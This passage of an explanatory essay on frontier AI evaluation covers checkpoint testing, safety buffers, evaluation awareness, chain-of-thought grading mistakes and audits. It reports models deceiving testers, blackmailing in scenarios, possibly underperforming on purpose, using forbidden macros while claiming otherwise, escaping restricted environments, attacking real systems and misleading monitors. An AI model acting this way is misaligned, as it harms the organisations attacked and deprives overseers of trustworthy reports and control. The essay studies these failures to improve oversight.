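The drawback is delay, because expert trials can take weeks and the developer has to leave the model unchanged while they run. A bad result also arrives late, when the developer may have no time to build the safeguards it needs. Developers are then tempted to shorten the tests, which is a separate problem.

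The other strategy is to test an earlier model and accept the result only if it falls far enough below the threshold, a margin called the safety buffer. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used this strategy, with early-warning tests meant to identify a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Anthropic's original policy also relied on a buffer. When OpenAI released o1, its rule applied to the model it was deploying, which had to score "medium" or below with its safeguards in place.

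#### The rule for carrying over a result

A result carries over to the released model only if:

score + expected later gain + margin for uncertainty + elicitation gap < threshold

The score is what the tested checkpoint achieved. The expected later gain is how much the remaining training will probably add to that score. A developer can estimate it from how much earlier models improved over the same stages. The margin for uncertainty covers noise in the test and errors in that estimate. The elicitation gap is an allowance for the additional capability a better-equipped user could get from the model.

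In an example with invented numbers, a test has a threshold of 60, an expected gain of 9 points, a margin of 8 and an elicitation gap of 5. For a checkpoint that scores 30, the total is 30 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 52, which is below 60, so the result carries over to the finished model. For a checkpoint that scores 40, the total is 62, so the developer needs to run a new test on a later version. The score of 40 is still 20 points below the threshold, so it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it is too high to rule out that the finished model will be.

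The buffer in this example is 22 points, so only scores below 38 carry over. The rule also shows how wrong a forecast can be before a result stops carrying over. With a score of 30, the later gain would have to reach 17 points, almost twice the forecast.

As with any gate, the developer needs to fix the three allowances before it sees the score. Otherwise, it could bring 62 below 60 by deciding that the gap was 2 points instead of 5. The rule also assumes that the score has room to rise as the model improves. On a test the model has nearly mastered, a large gain in ability might add only a point or two.

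#### A case near the threshold

Claude Mythos 5.2 became the subject of an argument because there was almost no buffer left before one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When METR refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a factor of 2 or more. METR's estimate reflected the use of a stronger internal model than Mythos 5.2, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close.

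Anthropic said in its system card that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its pace of progress. thezvi objects that nobody could be confident of this given METR's numbers. The rule above supports him, because the upper end of the interval exceeds 2 even without allowing for later gains. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models. Its policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, so it already makes some allowance for later gains.

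### What developers have tested

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, its system card covered two checkpoints. OpenAI tested the release version for disallowed content and jailbreaks, but used a near-final checkpoint for dangerous capability tests and outside red teaming (attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour). OpenAI argued that the earlier checkpoint's results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had only improved how well the model followed instructions and formats.

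A model that follows instructions better can also score better on a test of dangerous ability, which weakens this argument. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted in thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, gave nearly the same explanation for some surprisingly low scores, saying that the earlier checkpoint did not follow instructions as well as the released one. He defended testing the earlier checkpoint on the grounds that the tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. But certifying safety requires a high estimate of the model's ability, which a weaker checkpoint doesn't give.

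Some of the evidence also came from a third model. OpenAI reported that a monitor had flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but the responses it checked came from o1-preview.

OpenAI carried over far fewer results from earlier checkpoints for its next reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the company ran every test on the launched checkpoint except the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. These tests are the most expensive to repeat, so it was reasonable to economise there, but slow tests with human experts are often also the most informative.

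By late 2025, more developers stated that they ran their final tests on the released version. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' biological and chemical testing and recorded this statement for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. It recorded no such statement for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4. The statement covers only the final round of tests, so a developer could truthfully make it and still take some results from earlier checkpoints.

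#### The highest score from any snapshot

Anthropic combined the two strategies for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It tested several snapshots with full safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the release candidate. For tasks in which the model acts over many steps, Anthropic took several samples from each snapshot. Its capability assessment counted scores from any of these versions, and often reported the highest. Most other results in the system card come from the final, public version.

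Taking the highest score guards against the chance that the release candidate happened to do badly or had lost an ability that further training could restore. It is also cautious, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five equally capable snapshots each take a test with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will on average score about 3.5 points above their true level. Comparing the highest scores of two models is therefore risky when the developer tested more snapshots of one than of the other.

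The method could not provide a buffer where a model's scores had already reached the threshold. In automated AI research, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the need for its next level of safeguards. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of its employees. Such evidence makes it hard to say how large the buffer is, or whether there is one.

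#### Comparison with a stronger model

A developer that releases models every few weeks can sometimes avoid a full assessment by comparing the new model with one it has already tested. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such a comparison can show acceptable risk if the new model is either broadly less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one made safe by safeguards that the new model will also have. Testers should compare models at similar stages of development and prompt them in the same way.

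In May 2026, Anthropic skipped some of the manual testing for Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos, its most capable model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi largely accepted the reasoning but disliked the omission, because testers need to stay in practice. He also worried about double counting, since Mythos had been thought too dangerous to release. A weaker model is not safe just because a more dangerous one exists. It also matters who can use each model and with which safeguards.

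The comparison was closer for Opus 5 in July. On automated tests of chemical and biological ability, it did about as well as Mythos 5 and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area, based on additional evidence. For models that do not advance the frontier, the company may also skip the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Skipping them saves effort at little risk when the new model is clearly weaker, but it is harder to justify when the two models are nearly equal, because the omitted trial might have revealed a difference between them.

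In November 2026, outside evaluators were still testing models at different stages. METR assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release, later received the configurations OpenAI intended to launch, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, so most outsiders could not compare the tested versions with the released one until customers were already using it.

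### Testing with and without safeguards

The same release can require testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that testing without safeguards shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past them, whether by using a jailbreak, abusing a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, or stealing the weights. Testing with safeguards shows what an attacker can get from the product as sold, but this is only a lower bound on the possible harm because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

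| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Low risk, even if the developer releases the weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Restricted access through the developer's servers may be safe, but releasing the weights is not |
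| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | No release in any form without stronger safeguards |

A developer who tests only one version cannot tell which of these rows the model is in. A model that refuses every dangerous question could belong in the first row or the third, and the difference matters a great deal if someone steals the weights. The buffer rule also doesn't work for results from the version with safeguards, because refusals hide the size of the elicitation gap.

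Results from a version without safeguards may also fail to transfer to the released model. Developers often train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it to do other things, so there may be no checkpoint from just before the safeguards were added. They then have to build a helpful-only model for the tests and assume that it is at least as capable as the one they release. The helpful-only model may also still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described models as "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests, and criticised Anthropic for using the term "low-refusal" without giving a refusal rate.

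They found in early 2025 that companies rarely reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, even though its customers could fine-tune versions of that model without restrictions on the data. Outside evaluators also worked mainly with safeguarded models, possibly because companies gave them access to no others.

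Some recent tests are more complete because they cover several versions of a model. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards, with only the classifiers switched off, and with all its biological safeguards removed. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version refused the tasks. Together, these results mean that an attacker who got past the refusals would still have a model that could not run the campaign on its own.

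### When to repeat a test

A carried-over result eventually stops being valid, so a policy needs to state when the developer must test again. The main triggers have been a rise in computation, the passage of time, and a material change in the model or how people use it. Several policies measure computation as "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, effective compute doubles with the same number of chips.

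| Policy | What calls for a new test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | As an aim, every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test results equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
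| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model for release, or a change that makes the previous assessment no longer apply |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Each new model release, with a Risk Report on all models every three to six months |

A longer interval between tests needs a larger buffer, because the model can improve more before the next test. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points to the score in the earlier example. A fourfold increase is two doublings, which gives the expected gain of 9 points, so scores below 38 carry over. The limit would be 42.5 for a twofold interval and about 35 for a sixfold one.

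Developers know in advance when they will reach a compute trigger, but better scaffolding and user techniques can raise a model's ability without more training, so the early policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits between tests. Anthropic doubled its limit to six months in 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. A longer interval can produce better tests, but the last result then has to stay valid for twice as long.

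A material change is a more relevant trigger for retesting, because changes to the model can invalidate earlier results. But the developer decides what counts as material, and often cannot know without running a test. A sensible compromise is to run quick automated tests on every version and slower ones when the scores change. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers start with part of a benchmark and run all of it if the results come close to an area of concern. The forum adds that some new abilities, such as help with laboratory work through images or video, may deserve a full assessment even if the model's general scores are unremarkable.

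#### How independent reviewers rate the policies

Independent reviewers have rated the policies poorly overall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to testing and thresholds, the median was 17%. Even a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 39% on that part, the lowest such score among the four areas assessed.

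They recommend safety margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also want developers to keep checking safeguards after release, since new attacks and better scaffolding can weaken them even if the model stays the same. Some companies had made their commitments less specific over time without a clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had learned something or had just lowered the standard.

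These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising more than it did. But if a policy doesn't specify when to test again, outsiders can't tell whether a test is overdue.

### Updates after release

Developers keep changing models after release, usually in small steps. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025, covered a new model family, GPT-5.2, and described its safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's card for the October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has sections on jailbreaks, mental health, invented facts, deception and whether the models respect restrictions. These were the right tests to repeat because they mostly concern behaviour, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour enough to invalidate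 an earlier result.

Capability results can more reasonably carry over from one update to the next, but only if the developer measures the total gain since the last full assessment, not the gain since the previous version. In the example above, a model that scored 30 in its last full assessment has room to gain just under 17 points. Six updates that add 3 points each would use up that room, although none of them would look important on its own.

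A similar problem affects written arguments about safety. Anthropic presents its assessment of alignment risk, the danger from a model's own misconduct, as a set of changes from the previous assessment. For Mythos 5.2, it accepted that the model's greater skill at covert action had weakened several of its claims, but thought the conclusion still had enough support. thezvi likes the format and accepts that frequent releases make it almost unavoidable. But he fears the company will keep repeating an old argument after it has stopped being credible, because it can dismiss each change as marginal.

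### "Pro" versions

A developer can also make a released model more capable without further training, by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it. OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version that takes longer and costs much more. On 5 March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, and that they could find no published safety tests of it.

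They had noticed the issue after spending $6,000 to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro, having meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They guessed that for about two months, the strongest system available for some sensitive biology tasks had no published safety tests.

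A reader replied that Pro probably has the same weights as the ordinary model, with software that generates several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model should already account for what a malicious user could build around it. Anyone can partly reproduce Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having it choose among the answers. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably not a separate model and that others had raised the issue before. They maintained that the complete system needed testing because it is what people can use.

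The reply is right about the weights, but the extra computation can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the software always recognises a correct answer. With eight attempts, the chance of success rises to about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Real software sometimes chooses the wrong answer, and a model that fails once often fails again in the same way, so the true gain would usually be smaller. Extra attempts would help most on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as writing code that runs.

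The extra performance therefore belongs in the elicitation gap. If the ordinary model is far enough below the threshold to allow for it, testing Pro separately adds little. If the model is close, the developer needs to test Pro too. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because the ordinary model was near the High threshold and extra computation could raise the scores. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology and applied the safeguards that level requires. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also protect the Pro versions. But they could not check whether OpenAI had reasoned the same way about GPT-5.4, because they found no published estimate of how much Pro improves performance.

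## When test results steer the training

Developers often use test results to decide what to train next and which checkpoint to keep. This violates an assumption behind the rule for carrying over a result, which is that testing leaves the model unchanged. The released model is then partly a product of the tests it passed, so passing them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A larger safety buffer doesn't fix this if the score itself has become misleading.

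### The objection to the Claude 4 system card

The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. An outside critic objected that the company, which tested many snapshots during training, seemed to be following an unstated rule of training and testing until a snapshot passed enough of the tests, then releasing that snapshot. Under such a rule, an unsafe model that is released will also have passed most of the tests.

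The critic had two kinds of unsafe model in mind: one that recognises the tests and behaves well in order to be released, and one that has learned to avoid bad behaviour in the situations the developer tests but still misbehaves in situations nobody thought to include. The critic doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but said that very little of this confidence came from evidence in the card, since a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake might have published much the same document.

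Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge), examined an early snapshot of Opus 4. It found so much deception that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside Anthropic. Apollo did not test the released model. Anthropic believed that a new test would have produced more reassuring results, and it may have been right, but it based that belief on the same process that the critic was questioning.

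Some results were hard to interpret. In a test of subtle sabotage, Opus 4 was worse at hiding its bad behaviour than models that were weaker overall. It may have lacked the skill or underperformed on purpose. Anthropic did not discuss the second possibility in that part of the card. One of the assessment's authors later said that the team had fairly plausible harmless explanations but no strong assurance.

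### What the replies leave standing

Two of the assessment's authors replied to the critic that they had mostly searched for inputs that made the model behave badly, both by hand and with automated tools, rather than using a fixed set of tests. This was how they discovered that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative. A model cannot memorise a test that keeps changing, but one of them conceded that the objection then applies to the searches themselves. A developer could train until its best searches no longer find anything, and the model might still misbehave where nobody has searched.

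The authors also said they had done little retraining in response to the assessment. Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, and beyond some general efforts to improve its character, the team did not try to fix this. They did not understand the cause, and the only fix available was to train on examples much like the test itself, which they thought too narrow. Not training on such examples kept the test informative, but it also meant releasing a model with a known fault. Outsiders cannot infer from this decision how hard the company trained against its tests for later models. For more routine behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, the authors accepted the critic's description as accurate.

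One author argued that testing many snapshots makes deception easier to catch. If Opus 4 had been hiding its aims, it would very likely have slipped at some point in its development, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This argument is good as long as models deceive clumsily. The other author also relied on clumsiness, since Opus 4 seemed unable to fake good behaviour without leaving traces in its written reasoning. But the early snapshot that Apollo tested did slip badly, so the team needed to know whether later training had removed the tendency or only its visible signs. Scores could improve in either case.

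The most important reply was that the assessment was never meant as a safety case. The authors said they could not have based one mainly on alignment, because Opus 4 was not well enough aligned. The case for release depended on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, along with protections against misuse. This largely answers the charge that Anthropic had relied on a test it had trained the model to pass. But the answer will no longer hold once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and other readers asked how a better method would be developed in time. In April 2026 Anthropic warned in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that, without further progress, its methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems. It had released that model only to selected partners for defensive security work.

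One author said the team stopped once it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. The team gave less weight to tests that had heavily influenced the training, but it did not hold any test back until the end. Giving those tests less weight is sensible, but the people who decided how much less had also helped build the model.

### Choosing among checkpoints

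The objection combines two mechanisms. A developer can pick a checkpoint that happens to pass, or it can train on what the test measures, which makes unsafe models more likely to pass. The effect of picking a checkpoint is easier to calculate because it changes only which model the developer releases, not the models themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of training recipes are unsafe and that every checkpoint from an unsafe recipe is unsafe. An unsafe checkpoint passes the test 10% of the time and a safe one passes 95% of the time. If the developer tests one checkpoint and it passes, the chance that it is unsafe is:

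(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

Now suppose that the developer tests up to eight checkpoints from the same recipe and stops at the first pass. If the results are independent, an unsafe recipe produces at least one pass about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and a safe recipe almost always does. The chance that the passing model is unsafe rises to 0.114 / 0.914, or about 12.5%. The test is as accurate as before, but the risk is higher because an unsafe recipe has up to eight chances to pass.

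The 12.5% applies to someone who knows the procedure but not how many checkpoints failed. With these numbers, the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.6% if it passed on the first try, 32% if it passed on the second, and about 90% if it passed on the third. The last figure is so high because a safe recipe would rarely fail twice in a row. These figures assume that the developer fixed nothing between tries. Even so, they are a strong reason for developers to report failed checkpoints along with the one that passed.

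#### Holding a test back

A held-out evaluation is one whose results the developer uses only for the final judgement, not to guide training. If the model chosen from eight tries must also pass one independent held-out test of the same accuracy, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1.5%. The extra test more than cancels the effect of the eight tries, because an unsafe checkpoint would have to pass by mistake a second time, on a test that played no part in choosing it.

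Independence matters a great deal here, as some variations on the example show:

| Procedure | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Eight checkpoints that always pass or fail together | 2.6% |
| Eight checkpoints that give as much variety as three independent ones | 6.3% |
| Eight independent checkpoints | 12.5% |
| Eight independent checkpoints, then an independent held-out test | 1.5% |
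| The same, but half of the unsafe models that passed the first test also pass the held-out one | 7.0% |
| Up to three rounds of eight checkpoints, using the same held-out test each time | 3.9% |

Checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, so their results are probably correlated. This makes repeated testing less dangerous than you would expect from the 12.5% figure, since checkpoints near one that fails are likely to fail too. Correlation between the tests makes it more dangerous, because the trait that got an unsafe model through the earlier tests will often get it through a similar held-out test.

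It is also hard to keep a test held out, because a developer whose model fails will want to fix the problem and try again, and the test then starts to guide the training. The critic of the Claude 4 card recognised this and suggested that developers could at least consult some tests much less often than others. A stricter approach would be for a separate team to keep several held-out tests and retire each one after a model fails it. That costs more, and the developer can run out of good tests before it has evaluated every checkpoint.

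#### Two versions of Mythos 5

When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5, it had to choose between two versions, according to an assessment it published in September 2026. One version had trained in a few environments meant to teach it appropriate limits. In one type of environment, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other version had trained without these environments and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

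The company now considers removing the environments a mistake, and thinks it probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with later models. The tests could not reliably distinguish the two versions, so the company chose between them based on usability. A difference within the usual variation can still be real, and the company had reason to expect one because it had removed training aimed at the behaviour in question. Running the tests more times on both versions might have revealed it.

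### Training on what the test measures

A model can learn to do well on a test without acquiring the quality the test is meant to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. More runs on the same levels would not have exposed the error, because running right and seeking the coin gave the same result.

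In the numerical example, this kind of training raises the 10% chance that an unsafe model passes. If that chance rises to 60%, a model that passes a single test has a 13.6% chance of being unsafe, even if the developer tries only one checkpoint. If it rises to 95%, safe and unsafe models pass equally often, so a pass provides no information about safety and the chance that a passing model is unsafe is 20%, the same as before the test. A held-out test helps only if the training has not taught the model to pass that test too.

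Training against a test may still make models safer, even if it makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose it fixes half of the unsafe recipes but raises the pass rate of the remaining unsafe ones to 60%. Only 10% of recipes are then unsafe, but the chance that a passing model is unsafe rises from 2.6% to about 6.6%.

Capability tests have a related problem when a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. METR (2026) began measuring how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR had access to the released model's final checkpoint and full written reasoning, but could not produce a single clear figure because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

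### Evaluation awareness

Ordinary training can make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The rise came from changes in the model, not from less realistic test scenarios, so the same tests no longer measured quite the same thing by the end of the run.

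OpenAI found a similar increase across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It calls the wider pattern "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone might supervise or score the model when nothing in the scenario calls for it. OpenAI does not consider this harmful in itself. But a model would need to reason this way to get around monitoring, and later in training the habit may no longer be visible in what the model writes.

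OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges simple forms of deception, such as a model pretending to have finished a task, but reports no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and start scheming in seriously harmful ways. That was a fair summary of what the company had seen, but the absence of such evidence becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

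#### Awareness that the model does not mention

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview by examining its activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it works. One tool turned these into short plain-language descriptions, such as a note that the conversation appeared to be a safety test. Anthropic first removed test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. In the rest, it found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, though the model usually didn't mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous.

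For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions and found hidden awareness in only seven, or roughly 0.3%. Anthropic notes that subject matter could explain part of this difference, since the tests involved dramatic situations such as an imminent shutdown and the coding sessions mostly did not. It also reports no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios that prompted the most awareness.

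Anthropic got better evidence about whether awareness affects behaviour from a further experiment. It took an early version of the model, suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested or watched, and repeated its behavioural tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest change was a greater willingness to help with misuse, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small. Suppressing unrelated patterns had less effect, so disturbing the model probably does not by itself explain the result. The altered model still behaved better than two earlier, unaltered Claude models. Awareness had therefore made the test results look somewhat too good, but it did not account for most of the improvement over those models.

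Anthropic also found rare cases of unspoken reasoning about graders during training. In one case, the instructions forbade macros (small automated scripts). The model used them anyway and added an unused line to its code declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but a tool that describes the model's activations produced descriptions that referred to misleading one. The tool can be wrong, and the company did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

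One response is to make tests more realistic, with believable users, cluttered file systems and the tools the model would have in real use. The critic of the Claude 4 card proposed this in some detail, and one of the assessment's authors strongly agreed. It should help for a while, but another reader pointed out that language models learn by inferring what kind of source produced a text, so a more capable model will also be better at detecting an invented scenario.

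### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to monitor this reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. A monitor can sometimes find a bad intention in the reasoning before the model acts on it.

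A model's written reasoning is useful for detecting cheating only if training has not shaped it to look good. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning and lowers the reward whenever the model mentions a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by not writing it down, and RL reinforces whichever scores better. If the model stops writing the plan down but still cheats, a monitor reading its reasoning will find no sign of the plan.

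Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from graders. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* gives an example from training against scheming. The model first learned from examples that included both reasoning and actions. In the RL stage that followed, graders rewarded only the model's actions, without looking at its reasoning, so that training would not teach it to trick them. This still leaves some pressure on the reasoning, because the first-stage examples show the model what acceptable reasoning looks like.

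#### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. In part of the RL training of several recent models, graders had been able to read the chain of thought. The company found the problem when it ran a new system for detecting such cases on past training. It concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grades, and a general measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed about the same through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4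 Instant and found that this measure did not change, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It objected that a small effect on something important could still have gone unnoticed. Graders with access scored about 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those attempts, and lost reward only in those cases, it might have learned to stop mentioning it while the general measure stayed constant.

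That would have affected about 15 attempts in every million (0.015 × 0.001). Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. The total number of affected attempts could still be large, because the amount of RL training may have been enormous. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and found no substantial change in the properties it checked. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of its released models. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but suspected that rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear faster. It put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

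In its review, Redwood could not judge some important claims in the first draft, so OpenAI added information. Redwood thought the final version was reasonable for a reader who trusted OpenAI not to leave out anything important, but not at all convincing for one who assumed the company had chosen its evidence selectively.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake earlier, exposing the reasoning to graders in about 8% of the RL episodes for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the company's second such incident. It notes that the mistake did limited damage to the argument in Anthropic's risk report, which did not rely much on readable reasoning. It also praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but that praise turned out to be premature.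 Both companies had a rule against this kind of grading, or at least a clear reason to avoid it, but neither reliably checked that its training systems complied.

### What Anthropic's audit missed

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had previously reported milder forms of the same two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would get in the way of its task, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

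In its audits, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests: an exercise of this kind, tasks that a model cannot complete without breaking out of its restricted environment, and a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The rates below are the share of simulated runs in which each model misbehaved.

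| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the impossible security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to break out of the restricted environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row are informative because the test can catch at least one kind of badly behaved model. Anthropic also ran it on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flawed graders, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This partly answers the critic's question about what a misaligned model's results would have looked like. However, the altered Opus was not trying to hide its behaviour, and the test might miss a model that was.

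In the security exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Testers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The models were right that the situation was simulated, so the rates of harmful action are hard to apply to the real world. But in the real incident involving Mythos 5, the model also described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic suspects that training may contribute to this, because so many training environments are simulations.

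Written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews activity after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Hiding the reasoning from graders prevents one kind of distortion, but the model may still be wrong about its own situation.

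Anthropic also built a new test of biased reasoning from 12 scenarios, scored from 1 to 10 (lower is better). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been closely tracking this behaviour when it trained those models, so it could hardly have trained them to pass this test. The improvement is therefore better evidence than a similar gain on one of its regular audits. It may still be somewhat exaggerated, because Anthropic chose scenarios that had drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other existing models. Models not used to choose the scenarios would tend to look better by comparison.

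The next models' scores will be harder to interpret. Anthropic now runs the three new scenarios before every release and is expanding the training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. That training probably makes the models safer, and in one experiment a version of Mythos 5 that got more of it did better on the biased-reasoning test. But the training closely resembles the new security exercise, which has no permitted solution. A future model could pass by learning to stop when a task looks like one of Anthropic's impossible ones. To check whether it had learned anything broader, the company would need impossible tasks of a kind it had kept out of both the training and the regular audits.

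## Gates before internal use and before further training

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. A gate at public release could not have prevented these incidents. METR had argued in January 2025 that such a gate comes too late. Before anyone outside the company can use a model, a thief may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may take actions that nobody authorised.

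### The case for an earlier gate

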